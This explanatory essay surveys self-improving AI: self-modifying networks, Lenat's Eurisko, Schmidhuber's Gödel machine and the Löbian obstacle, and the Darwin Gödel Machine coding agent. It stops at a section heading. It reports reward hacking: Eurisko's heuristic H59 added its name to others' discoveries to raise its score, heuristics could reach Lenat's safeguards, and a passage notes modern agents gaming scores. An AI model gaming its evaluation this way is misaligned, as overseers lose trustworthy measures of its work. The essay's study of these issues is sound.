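In *Software 2.0*, Andrej Karpathy (2017), then head of AI at Tesla, made the best-known version of this argument. He calls ordinary code "Software 1.0" and a network's weights "Software 2.0", a program in a language that people find very hard to write. The training data and the network's basic design are then the source code, because developers work on those. Training compiles them into the weights, which correspond to the binary. To correct a failure, developers add labelled examples and train again.

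The two small programs also look more alike on this view. Adding 1 turned the instruction 5100 into 5101, and adding 2.4 turned the weight 0 into 2.4. The processor running the first program and the line that computes wx in the second stayed the same, but each did something different afterwards because a stored number had changed.

In a more literal example, Takehi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write networks for simple video games from scratch, without training. For Breakout, in which a paddle has to hit a ball, Astra devised a procedure that calculates where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then wrote it as weights. The network averaged 517 points, against 25 for one that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps. The result shows that weights can hold a program in the ordinary sense, but as Maier points out, it amounts to compiling a hand-designed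 algorithm into a network and doesn't show that Astra understands weights that come from training.

In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 set all 5,994 weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and banned any fitting or searching. Claude built the network from hand-drawn filters and templates, much as researchers did before deep learning. Both models programmed in weights using methods that people would otherwise have written as code.

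### Networks that change their own weights

If weights are a program, a network could in principle be a self-modifying one. Jürgen Schmidhuber, the computer scientist who later designed the Gödel machine, published such a network in 1993. In ordinary training, separate code, like the update line in the first example, changes the weights. Schmidhuber gave the network extra outputs that let it select and change its own weights while it ran, including the weights that controlled the changes. This is called a self-referential weight matrix.

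Irie, Schlag, Csordás and Schmidhuber published a more practical version in 2022. The weights form a matrix W, a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. For each input, W produces its usual output and also two further lists, k and q, and a number b that sets the size of the change. Leaving out some scaling, the update is

new W = W + b(Wq − Wk)kᵀ

where kᵀ is k written as a row. To see what this does, suppose that b is 1 and k has length 1. Multiplying the new matrix by k then gives Wk + (Wq − Wk), which is Wq. The network has changed itself so that it now responds to k as it used to respond to q. And because k, q and b all came from W, the new W will also choose its next change differently.

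This is self-modification by any reasonable definition, entirely in the weights. People wrote the update formula, and it never changes. Ordinary gradient descent over many practice tasks sets the starting values of W so that the network's changes to itself tend to help. While the network is running, nothing tests an individual change before it takes effect. Irie and colleagues tested the method on classifying images after seeing a few examples and on simple video games, where it was competitive with other methods. The large language models in wide use don't work this way.

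The objection is therefore right in principle. Whether something counts as code or data depends on which level of the machine one is describing. Nothing about weights prevents a system from modifying itself, so calling them "only data" is a bad reason to dismiss the possibility.

### Differences that remain in practice

A network's weights are hard to read even if we call them a program. Karpathy concedes that it is "very hard to tell" how a large trained network works, and reports that he tried coding directly in weights and found it hard. By contrast, anyone with the machine's manual can say what 5101 does. Compiled programs are hard to read too, but programmers normally keep the source code, with its names and comments. A network's closest equivalent to source code is its training data, which shows what the developers wanted but little about how the network does it.

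Changing a single answer is also harder with weights than with code. Suppose the one-weight model has reached w = 3, and somebody wants it to answer 5 when x = 1. In code this takes one extra line, "if x is 1, answer 5", and every other answer stays the same. Setting w to 5 gives the right answer for x = 1 but changes the answer for x = 2 from 6 to 10. A larger network can give both 5 for x = 1 and 6 for x = 2, but somebody has to find weights that do this, usually by training on the two examples together.

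Astra's repair had the same property, even though it changed so few weights. As a welcome side effect, the score for following instructions rose from 21% to 62%. Maier notes that in an earlier attempt, the model Astra edited when it was allowed 25 test runs followed instructions worse than the one it edited with only 10 (39.9% against 49.0%). Edits to ordinary code can also have surprising effects elsewhere, but programmers divide code into parts partly to limit them, whereas gradient descent isn't designed to limit them unless somebody builds that goal into the training.

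The two kinds of change also need different checks. A programmer can prove line by line that the list-adding loop adds cells 100 to 149 and then stops. A just-in-time compiler's fast version of a program must give the same results as the slow one. An edit to a language model can't be held to that standard, because it is meant to change the answers. Developers can list the 131,072 weights Astra changed, but they still have to run the model to find out whether it got better. The answer also depends on what they compare it with. The edited model scored six times as high as the unedited model in its thinking mode, but about the same as the unedited model with that mode switched off.

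## Eurisko, a program of the 1980s that rewrote its own rules

Eurisko was a symbolic system, with no trained weights, that Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed at Stanford University. It changed its own rules in ways that Lenat had not planned and sometimes could not explain at first.

Eurisko's rules were heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but aren't guaranteed to work. In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982), Lenat calls them "compiled hindsight". A program that records what worked and what failed might therefore be able to write new ones.

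### From AM to Eurisko

Lenat's earlier program AM, finished in 1976, started with concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics for making and judging new concepts. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traces how it got from there to prime numbers. When some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, one heuristic defined the overlap as a new concept. AM found that some factorisations of numbers are pairs, defined the set of those factorisations, and then looked at which numbers have them, which are the primes. Another heuristic restricted addition to primes. The sums turned out to be the even numbers, and AM proposed Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians had known since the 18th century.

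Then AM stalled, because it had moved from sets to numbers but had no new heuristics suited to numbers. Lenat's remedy looked simple. He would make heuristics one more field for the program to explore.

Eurisko therefore stored heuristics in the same form as everything else. In Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), each concept is a record with named entries called slots. The record for a spaceship's energy gun has slots for the kind of thing it is, the ranges at which it can hit, and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The record for a heuristic has slots for the conditions under which it applies, the actions it carries out, and its worth. A heuristic that could alter a concept could therefore alter another heuristic or itself.

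### How heuristics changed a heuristic

Lenat describes what happened to one heuristic, H12:

1. H12 had worked many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything with a long record of success, so it added "generalise H12" to a list of tasks.
2. When the task came up, a third heuristic found that H12 had a quick preliminary test whose conditions were joined by AND. It made a copy, H12′, with OR in place of AND.
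3. Eurisko used H12′ and kept records. The copy passed the preliminary test much more often, since one condition was now enough. But it passed the full test no more often than H12 did, and the preliminary test was no faster.
4. Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Another was never to generalise the preliminary test, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot.
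5. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each of them only some of the time and recorded the results. The first and a variant of the second became permanent.

The edit to H12 failed, but it led to a rule for making better edits. This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale. Eurisko would avoid one or two kinds of bad edit, so its next attempt to generalise a heuristic would waste less time.

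### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko's best-known success was in a tournament of the science-fiction wargame Traveller. Each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 adjustable features and a fleet could have up to 100 different ships, so nobody could search all the designs. The battles needed little skill, and the better fleet usually won.

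Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the game and gave Eurisko a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko then altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and wrote rules that would have picked the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles and used the ones that passed to choose the next alterations. The alterations were random at first, but soon they followed rules such as "more armour is better". In all, Eurisko ran for about 1,300 hours.

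Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most rivals brought about 20 large ships, each built around one huge gun. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left Eurisko with 81 ships and its rival with 15. The second left 70 against 11, and two more left 46 against 1. The fleet won the tournament. Three years later, Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played Traveller by hand.

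Eurisko discovered one of the fleet's ships by chance. In a simulated battle, a lifeboat was the only survivor on its side because nothing could hit it, and Eurisko made it a rule that every fleet should include such a ship. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko were losing, he could leave only this ship in the front line, repair all the others and in effect restart the battle. The opponent surrendered without fighting.

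The organisers changed the rules for 1982, including by banning repairs. Many of Eurisko's designs were now useless, but its more general rules still worked. One was that the best choice is usually nearly extreme. Eurisko used it to design a ship with almost no defences. This ship filled a key role in a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships, and that fleet won too. This is good evidence that rules Eurisko had written made it better at later work, though that work was a variant of the same game.

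Lenat admits that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules and little that would apply to real navies. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

Lenat also had a large part in the result. Each morning he went through the night's output, deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones he understood and liked, so both he and a simulator evaluated the program's work. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and thought that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them. The 60/40 split is an impression, since Lenat reports no run without the morning review.

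### Circuits, mathematics and Eurisko's own code

Eurisko also produced useful results in designing three-dimensional microchips, which Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons describe in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (1982). One was a simple device that computes two logical functions at once. The search took about ten times as much computer time as designing the fleets, and only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting.

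In a simulation of biological evolution, Eurisko used rules to choose mutations. Under one rule, a mutation that weakened an animal's defences should often come with another that made it more alert to predators. Lenat reports rapid progress with such rules and almost none with random mutations, but gives no figures.

Eurisko's results in mathematics were more disappointing. After about 500 hours, it had evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics. One of these was to look for a fast way of computing an inverse function before using it even once, which came from the experience that multiplying is quick and factorising is slow. But Eurisko found none of the powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory that Lenat had hoped for. It had been built to supply such heuristics because AM had stalled in mathematics without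 them. Lenat suggests that mathematicians had already explored the field too well, or that Eurisko's way of representing it was too rigid.

Eurisko had even less success with its own program code. Lenat gave it descriptions of about half its own functions, and it tried replacing one kind of equality test with a faster, stricter kind. Most of these replacements caused bugs, but a few were improvements. Lenat had also stored the program's main control loop in an editable form so that Eurisko could improve it, but its changes there "always resulted in bugs".

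### Heuristics that gained credit without useful work

H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see why it was so good. He monitored it more closely and found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually made a small part of the code inaccessible to them. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes such heuristics as parasites that captured "the very criterion that scored them". Some present-day agents game their scores similarly. Ren and colleagues conclude that self-improving systems need robust internal evaluation.

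The heuristic H59 shows that a rising score inside a self-modifying system is evidence of improvement only if the system can't alter the scoring. The Traveller tournament was better evidence because Eurisko's heuristics couldn't change the results.

Eurisko wrote another heuristic for deleting every heuristic that the program had written. Because this rule also applied to itself, it was among the first deleted, which ended the problem without intervention.

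### Why small edits worked on mathematics

Lenat came to think that AM's success depended heavily on Lisp, the programming language in which he wrote it. AM defined each concept by a short piece of Lisp that tested whether something was an example. The test for a set of sets, put into English, was:

*s is a set, and every member of s is a set.*

If a program takes the Lisp test for a set of sets and replaces "set" with "list" throughout, it gets the test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Many ideas in elementary mathematics are this short in Lisp, so small edits to one often produce another. AM was really exploring short Lisp programs, and Lenat admits that this makes its success look "much more like a fluke".

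According to the same account, AM stalled because its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page as it built new concepts out of old ones, and the same small edits rarely produced anything useful. Heuristics were harder to edit usefully from the start. Many had conditions or actions more than a page long, and editing them almost always produced useless rules.

Lenat solved this by changing the notation. For example, he noticed that many heuristics ended by printing something, so he created a slot for final printing and moved those commands into it. He repeated this until a heuristic's code was spread over dozens of specialised slots and the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Small edits then began to work on heuristics too. But the program kept needing new kinds of slots, about one for every seven new heuristics. Eurisko proposed some of these slots itself.

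Lenat and Brown argue more generally in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that programs of this kind work as long as small changes in form tend to produce meaningful changes in content. On this view, much of the programs' apparent creativity comes from whoever designed the notation.

Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko, offers another explanation, that discovery stops when a program can't use its new concepts to build further ones. AM's step from sets to numbers is an example. A heuristic called CANONIZE replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, T, so that any two lists of the same length became identical. A list of three Ts could then stand for the number 3. But AM used CANONIZE only once. The heuristic could recognise only a few ways of altering lists, all fixed in advance, and lists of Ts gave it nothing further to work on. Haase also points out that Lenat, not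 AM, named these lists "Numbers" and so connected them with what people mean by the word.

The two explanations are compatible, since both attribute the problem to how the program represents its concepts, but neither has had a proper test. Lenat concedes that his argument is circular, because he drew his criteria from the same successes and failures they are supposed to explain. In October 1987 Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up experiments needed to find out why it succeeded and why it stalled.

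### Criticism of AM and the recovered code

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, had already made a similar complaint. They used the program as an example of AI research that produces impressive behaviour but doesn't make its theory clear enough for other researchers to build on. They called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat strongly agreed with the general point but wished they had chosen someone else's program. Lenat and Brown's explanation appeared in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence* as the criticism.

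Eurisko was even harder to check, because Lenat did not share its source code and later said he had kept no copy. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, a programmer known as White_Flame found the code for AM and Eurisko in a public archive of Stanford's old files. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that another programmer, seveno4, soon had Eurisko running "with almost no changes". *EURISKO*, the page seveno4 published with the code, gives instructions for running the program but no results. *eurisko lives*, a post on a Traveller forum, mentions a promise to release the files for the game later.

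Nobody seems to have published findings from the recovered code yet. *Executable Archaeology* (2026) reconstructed and ran the original code of the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program from 1956, so such work is possible. The most useful experiment would be to switch off Eurisko's heuristics that alter other heuristics and see how much worse it does. Another would be to leave out Lenat's morning review. Until somebody tries these, it is hard to say how much of Eurisko's success came from rewriting its own rules and how much from simulating many fleets and having a person pick the good ideas.

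### Why the improvement did not compound

Eurisko met the definition of recursive self-improvement in some cases. The failed edit to H12 improved later edits, and rules from the 1981 tournament helped in 1982. But these gains did not lead to accelerating progress. In one run, Eurisko gave the Traveller game its own list of tasks, ran out of things to try, and days later merged what was left back into the list for games in general.

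One likely reason is that heuristics take so much work to test. Lenat estimates that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helps. Heuristics for improving heuristics could have sped up everything else, but they presumably took even longer to test and so were the slowest to find.

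Eurisko also depended on work that its heuristics mostly couldn't do. Lenat chose the fields, typed in their basic concepts, designed much of the notation and threw out bad rules. Eurisko had access to all its own rules, but this didn't enable it to take over that work. When it tried to improve the control loop that ran the rules, it only broke the loop.

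## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof

A Gödel machine would have to prove that an edit helps before making it, whereas Eurisko tried its edits first and found out afterwards whether they helped. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the design as a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for proofs. It is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself. Nobody seems to have built a complete Gödel machine, so the evidence about it consists of theorems.

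### The parts of the machine

At the start, the software has two parts that share the computer's time. One is an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world. It could be any learning program, such as one that sorts mail, and need not be very good. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for a rewrite and a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

The searcher starts from axioms, statements that it may use without proof. The designers write these into the initial program. They describe:

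- the hardware, for example that a certain counter goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere;
- rewards and costs, such as 3 points whenever a certain input arrives;
- the environment, meaning whatever the designers know about how inputs depend on the machine's outputs;
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols;
- the machine's initial state, including its own code;
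- the utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximise.

A program can contain a full description of itself. Programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own source code. It stores the text once and uses it twice, as instructions and as data, so the description doesn't have to contain another description, and so on.

The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which build a proof line by line using six instructions. One adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. Others delete a line to save memory, propose a rewrite, and check whether the last line is the theorem the machine needs. The sixth copies the current contents of part of the memory into the proof as a fact, so the proof can use an input the machine has received or the result of running a program. None of the six can add a line that breaks the rules,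 so a proof technique can't credit itself with a success the way Eurisko's H59 did.

### The condition for a rewrite

In the standard version, the utility of a situation is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is everything in the machine's memory, including its code, and Env is the state of the environment. The reward at step t is r(t), and T is the last step. E[… | s, Env] is the expected value given s and Env, which is an average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Designers could choose a different formula, such as one based on the worst case.

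The machine rewrites itself only after proving what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit in memory. If it is 1, the machine hands control to the proposed rewrite, switchprog. If it is 0, the machine carries on as before, which includes searching for other rewrites. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. The theorem is that switching to switchprog at t₁ has a higher expected utility than continuing to search.

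When a proof ends in a line of this form, a short routine checks that there is still time before t₁, sets the bit to 1, waits for t₁ to pass and starts switchprog. The new program can overwrite everything except a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock and the inputs. The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, without calculating either one.

A rewrite might only change how the two parts share the computer's time. A machine with a life of a hundred years might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. It could also replace its utility function, but only after proving that the switch would yield more utility under the old one. If repeating one simple action forever earned the most reward, the machine might delete its proof searcher.

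### Why an accepted rewrite is globally optimal

A program that takes every improvement it finds can get stuck, because a small gain now may rule out a larger one later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that a Gödel machine avoids this, because starting an accepted rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. The theorem holds for any utility function that designers can write in the formal language, provided the axioms are consistent (they don't lead to a contradiction).

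This follows almost immediately from the target theorem, because "continue to search" includes everything the searcher would find later. Suppose 1,000 steps remain and the machine earns 1 point per step. Rewrite A takes 10 steps to install and then earns 2 points per step. If the machine keeps searching, at step 100 it will find rewrite B, which also takes 10 steps to install but then earns 3 points per step. Waiting for B earns 100 points before the installation and 890 × 3 points after it, or 2,770 in all.

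If A deletes the proof searcher, switching to it earns only 990 × 2, or 1,980. The target theorem for A is then false, so the machine can't prove it from true axioms. If A keeps the searcher, and the searcher still finds B at step 100, switching earns 90 × 2 + 890 × 3, or 2,850, so this version of A passes.

The same reasoning applies to improvements in the machine's ability to improve itself. A rewrite's utility includes its effect on all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a separate proof for each level of "improving how it improves". A rewrite that made the proof searcher faster would be recursive self-improvement in the full sense.

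The phrase "globally optimal" overstates the theorem, though. The comparison covers only what this searcher would find in the machine's remaining life, as measured by this utility function. A far better program might exist that the searcher would never reach. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any rewrite will happen. A machine that never proves a target theorem keeps its original problem solver for life, and that solver gets less computing time than it would without the searcher.

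Consistent axioms aren't enough either, because they can still be false. An axiom that a mail assistant's user will never change jobs contradicts no other axiom, but a machine that relied on it could "prove" that a harmful rewrite was useful.

### Unprovable improvements, unknown worlds and slow searches

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some of these may be target theorems, in which case the machine has to ignore the improvements they describe. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong, because people often adopt unproved improvements. SpamAssassin's developers, for example, accepted new scores because the scores sorted a million messages well. A Gödel machine could run such a test and record the result as a fact in its proof, but it would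 also need an axiom that connects the test messages with future mail.

Schmidhuber has a better answer to the objection from Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding what programs will do. The theorem concerns all programs and unlimited inputs, but a Gödel machine has a limited lifetime and needs a proof about only one program at a time. Many individual programs have properties that are easy to prove.

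The environment is a more serious obstacle. A mail assistant's environment includes the people who write the mail, and nobody has axioms for them. Schmidhuber points out that the axioms can be very weak, such as an assumption that the inputs follow some computable probability distribution. But weaker axioms prove less, and it is hard to see how one this weak could show that a particular change to a spam filter will improve it.

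The machine is also part of the world it has to describe. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that an agent in this position can't have a complete model of the world, because the model would have to include every detail of the agent, and "an agent can't fit inside its own head". The self-printing trick gives the machine a copy of its code but doesn't predict everything the code will do. The machine's axioms about the world therefore have to be approximate, which limits how reliable its proofs can be.

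The utility function can be wrong as well. If designers reward the assistant for every day without a complaint, a rewrite that makes it harder to complain might provably raise utility. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), which calls the Gödel machine's test a "proof-carrying gate", reports the related result that a system's true score can fall because a stand-in measure differs from the real objective, even if the system never changes its goals.

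Finally, the search may take far too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of the time equal to its probability, and longer techniques have lower probabilities. The search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest technique would take alone, which computer scientists call an optimal order of complexity, but the constant can be enormous. If the language has 10 instructions and the right technique is 20 instructions long, its probability is 1 in 10²⁰. If running that technique takes 1,000 steps, the search takes around 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps per second. The machine could later speed up its searcher, but it has to use the original, slow searcher to find the proof for that change. Schmidhuber suggests adding useful theorems to the axioms at the start, but doesn't specify which ones.

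### The Löbian obstacle

In the example with rewrites A and B, the good version of A kept the proof searcher. To approve that version, the machine has to show that later rewrites it hasn't found yet will be beneficial. The natural argument is that every later rewrite will come with a proof and that whatever the machine proves is true, but the machine can't prove the second claim.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system, such as the machine's axioms and rules, and let P be any statement. Löb's theorem says:

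*If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.*

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can prove P. If T could prove this implication for every statement, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and would then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

Löb's theorem follows in a few steps from another of Gödel's results, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

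1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
2. Add "P is false" to T as an extra axiom. The larger system can then prove that T does not prove P.
3. Adding "P is false" leads to a contradiction exactly when T proves P. So in proving that T does not prove P, the larger system has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the larger system must be inconsistent. Therefore T proves P.

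Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show how this affects an agent that has a safe default action and a clever component that is not fully trusted. The component may suggest another action, but the agent takes it only if the suggestion comes with a proof in T that the action is at least as good as the default. An outsider who believes T's theorems can see that this agent never does worse than its default.

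Now suppose the agent is considering a successor with the same design and a better suggester. The outsider's argument is that the successor will either take its default action or take one with a proof, and that proved statements are true. The agent can't use this argument, because it can't prove in T that statements proved in T are true. It therefore can't justify an obviously safe rewrite.

A Gödel machine is almost the same agent, with "continue to search" as the default, and Fallenstein and Soares find that the obstacle applies to it too. It can't use the general argument to approve a successor that relies on the same axioms. It also can't prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than continuing to search. Because it can't prove that its axioms are consistent, it can't rule out that they contain a contradiction, which would let the searcher "prove" anything and might, by luck, lead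 it to accept the best program of all.

There are exceptions. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the greatest possible reward comes from pressing a lever repeatedly. Nothing the searcher might find later could beat pressing it from now on, so the machine can prove the target theorem without trusting its future proofs. Schmidhuber also suggests it may be easy to justify making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But that case seems to require trusting future proofs, since finding them sooner only helps if what they prove is true.

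### Partial solutions

Adding an axiom that T's proofs are trustworthy doesn't solve this, because by Löb's theorem it makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the procrastination paradox, in which an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't mind when. The agent reasons that if it waits, it will be in the same position at the next step, and will then either press the button or have a good argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. It reasons like this at every step, so it never presses the button.

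Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed a workaround in which each version of the machine trusts only systems weaker than its own. T₀ is standard set theory, T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that T₀'s proofs are trustworthy, and so on. A machine that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can't approve another successor this way.

Fallenstein found a better arrangement, an endless sequence of systems in which each one trusts the next, but only on claims that something checkable holds at every point in time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". This permits any number of rewrites in Fallenstein and Soares's model, but they had difficulty applying their methods to Gödel machines.

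Another approach is to change the logic. Löb's theorem depends on certain assumptions about what it means to prove or believe something. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics that avoid the obstacle and still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief.

An agent could also give up certainty and reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for such reasoning, an observation they credit to Stuart Armstrong. They sketch proofs that, under restrictive conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility would never strictly prefer to modify itself. In their most realistic version, a self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choices as accurately as if it already knew them, which Demski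 and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. An agent that only has to leave itself unchanged also has an easier task than one that must recognise a better successor.

The Löbian obstacle limits systems that require proof. It doesn't rule out an AI improving itself by trial and error, as Eurisko did in a small way. But giving up proof doesn't remove every problem of self-trust. The argument about the button requires only enough confidence in one's later reasoning, not formal logic, and Fallenstein and Soares report that it also defeats an earlier system based on probabilities.

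### Cheap machine-checked proofs in 2026

Proof search has become much cheaper since 2003. In May 2026, Google DeepMind described an agent in which a language model writes proofs in Lean, the proof language AlphaProof also uses, and revises them until the checker accepts one. According to *Who verifies the verifier?*, an essay on this work, the agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A model that picks promising steps avoids most of the blind search that would take Schmidhuber's searcher millions of years.

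Proofs about programs are also getting easier to produce. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that a Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in weeks, with more than 100,000 lines of checked proof. A talk from Lean (2026) describes Kraken, a formal model of the x64 processors in most servers. This model is close to the hardware axioms that a Gödel machine needs. But verified code still takes so much work to write that developers rarely use it in production, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026).

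With these tools, somebody could probably build a modest Gödel machine for rewrites that keep a program's outputs the same and provably reduce its running time. Such a machine would resemble Yampolskiy's self-compiling compiler, which soon stops improving.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply a formal model of the world. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, points out that Lean still can't check whether a formal statement means what its author meant. In mathematics, a person can compare a short formal statement with the original problem, but the statement for a mail assistant would have to include axioms about its users and about spammers trying to get around it.

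Proving that a program will perform well is much harder than proving that its answers are correct, even with a perfect model of the task. One of Schmidhuber's example tasks, which is entirely formal, is to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, with a larger reward for a faster answer. A trained network that suggests proof steps would probably help, but the Gödel machine would have to prove that the network raises the expected reward before adopting it. Nobody knows how to prove that about a large trained network, so developers measure how many problems it solves instead.

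*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the optimality guarantee to a language model that improves itself, but it still covers only changes with a certified proof. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) notes that practical systems test their changes instead. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) require statistical evidence for each change. This provides a weaker guarantee by limiting, under certain assumptions, the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help.

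## The Darwin Gödel Machine and other agents that edit their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own harness. It tests each new version on programming tasks, whereas the original Gödel machine would have needed a proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues start with one simple agent and let it and its descendants edit their own Python code. The base model's weights stay fixed, and only the harness changes, because it is ordinary source code that the model can read and edit.

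### One round of the loop

The first agent was simple on purpose. Its harness gave the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a request to a software engineer.
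3. The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes the change in a copy of its own code. The changed copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it gets 50 more, and on the harder of two benchmarks the strongest children get a further 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

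The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. An agent with score a and n working children gets the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents. One scores 50% and has no children, another scores 50% and has four, and the last scores 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.5, 0.1 and about 0.05, so their chances are about 77%, 15% and 7%. Even the weak agent becomes a parent now and then.

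The parent changes a copy of itself and stays in the archive as it was, so strictly speaking this isn't self-modifying code. Gödel Agent, which Ren and colleagues place in the same line of work, comes closer because it replaces parts of its own program while the program is running.

### Scores, cost and the archive

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of shorter exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

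An engineer might have made the same improvements. The agent changed its editing tool to show selected lines and replace a particular piece of text, so it no longer had to overwrite a whole file to change one line. Later versions made several attempts at a task and called a model again to choose the best one. The resulting agent did about as well as OpenHands, which solved 51% of the same 200 tasks and was then the best openly available agent whose SWE-bench score the benchmark's team had reproduced.

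Some of the gains carried over to other base models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the run, the evolved harness solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original. On Polyglot, though, the evolved harness added only about one percentage point with each of two Claude models.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, mostly because Zhang and colleagues had to test so many agents. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350.

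Those scores and prices are now out of date. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting harness with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It solved 64% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks before any self-editing. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the newer model apparently helped the simple harness more than self-editing for two weeks did in 2025. With the same model, a complete run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the benchmark, cost about $45.

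Keeping old agents greatly improved the results in experiments that Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran in 2025. When they removed the archive and always continued from the latest working agent, a bad edit damaged every later agent. The final score was 23% on SWE-bench and 14% on the Polyglot sample, compared with the full system's 38% on that sample. Always continuing from the best agent so far gave 39.7% and 30%. This variant imitates the method in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which describes another self-editing agent developed at about the same time. The variant did worse than the full system because some useful changes lower the score at first. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two such drops.

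### Changing how the agent decides what to edit

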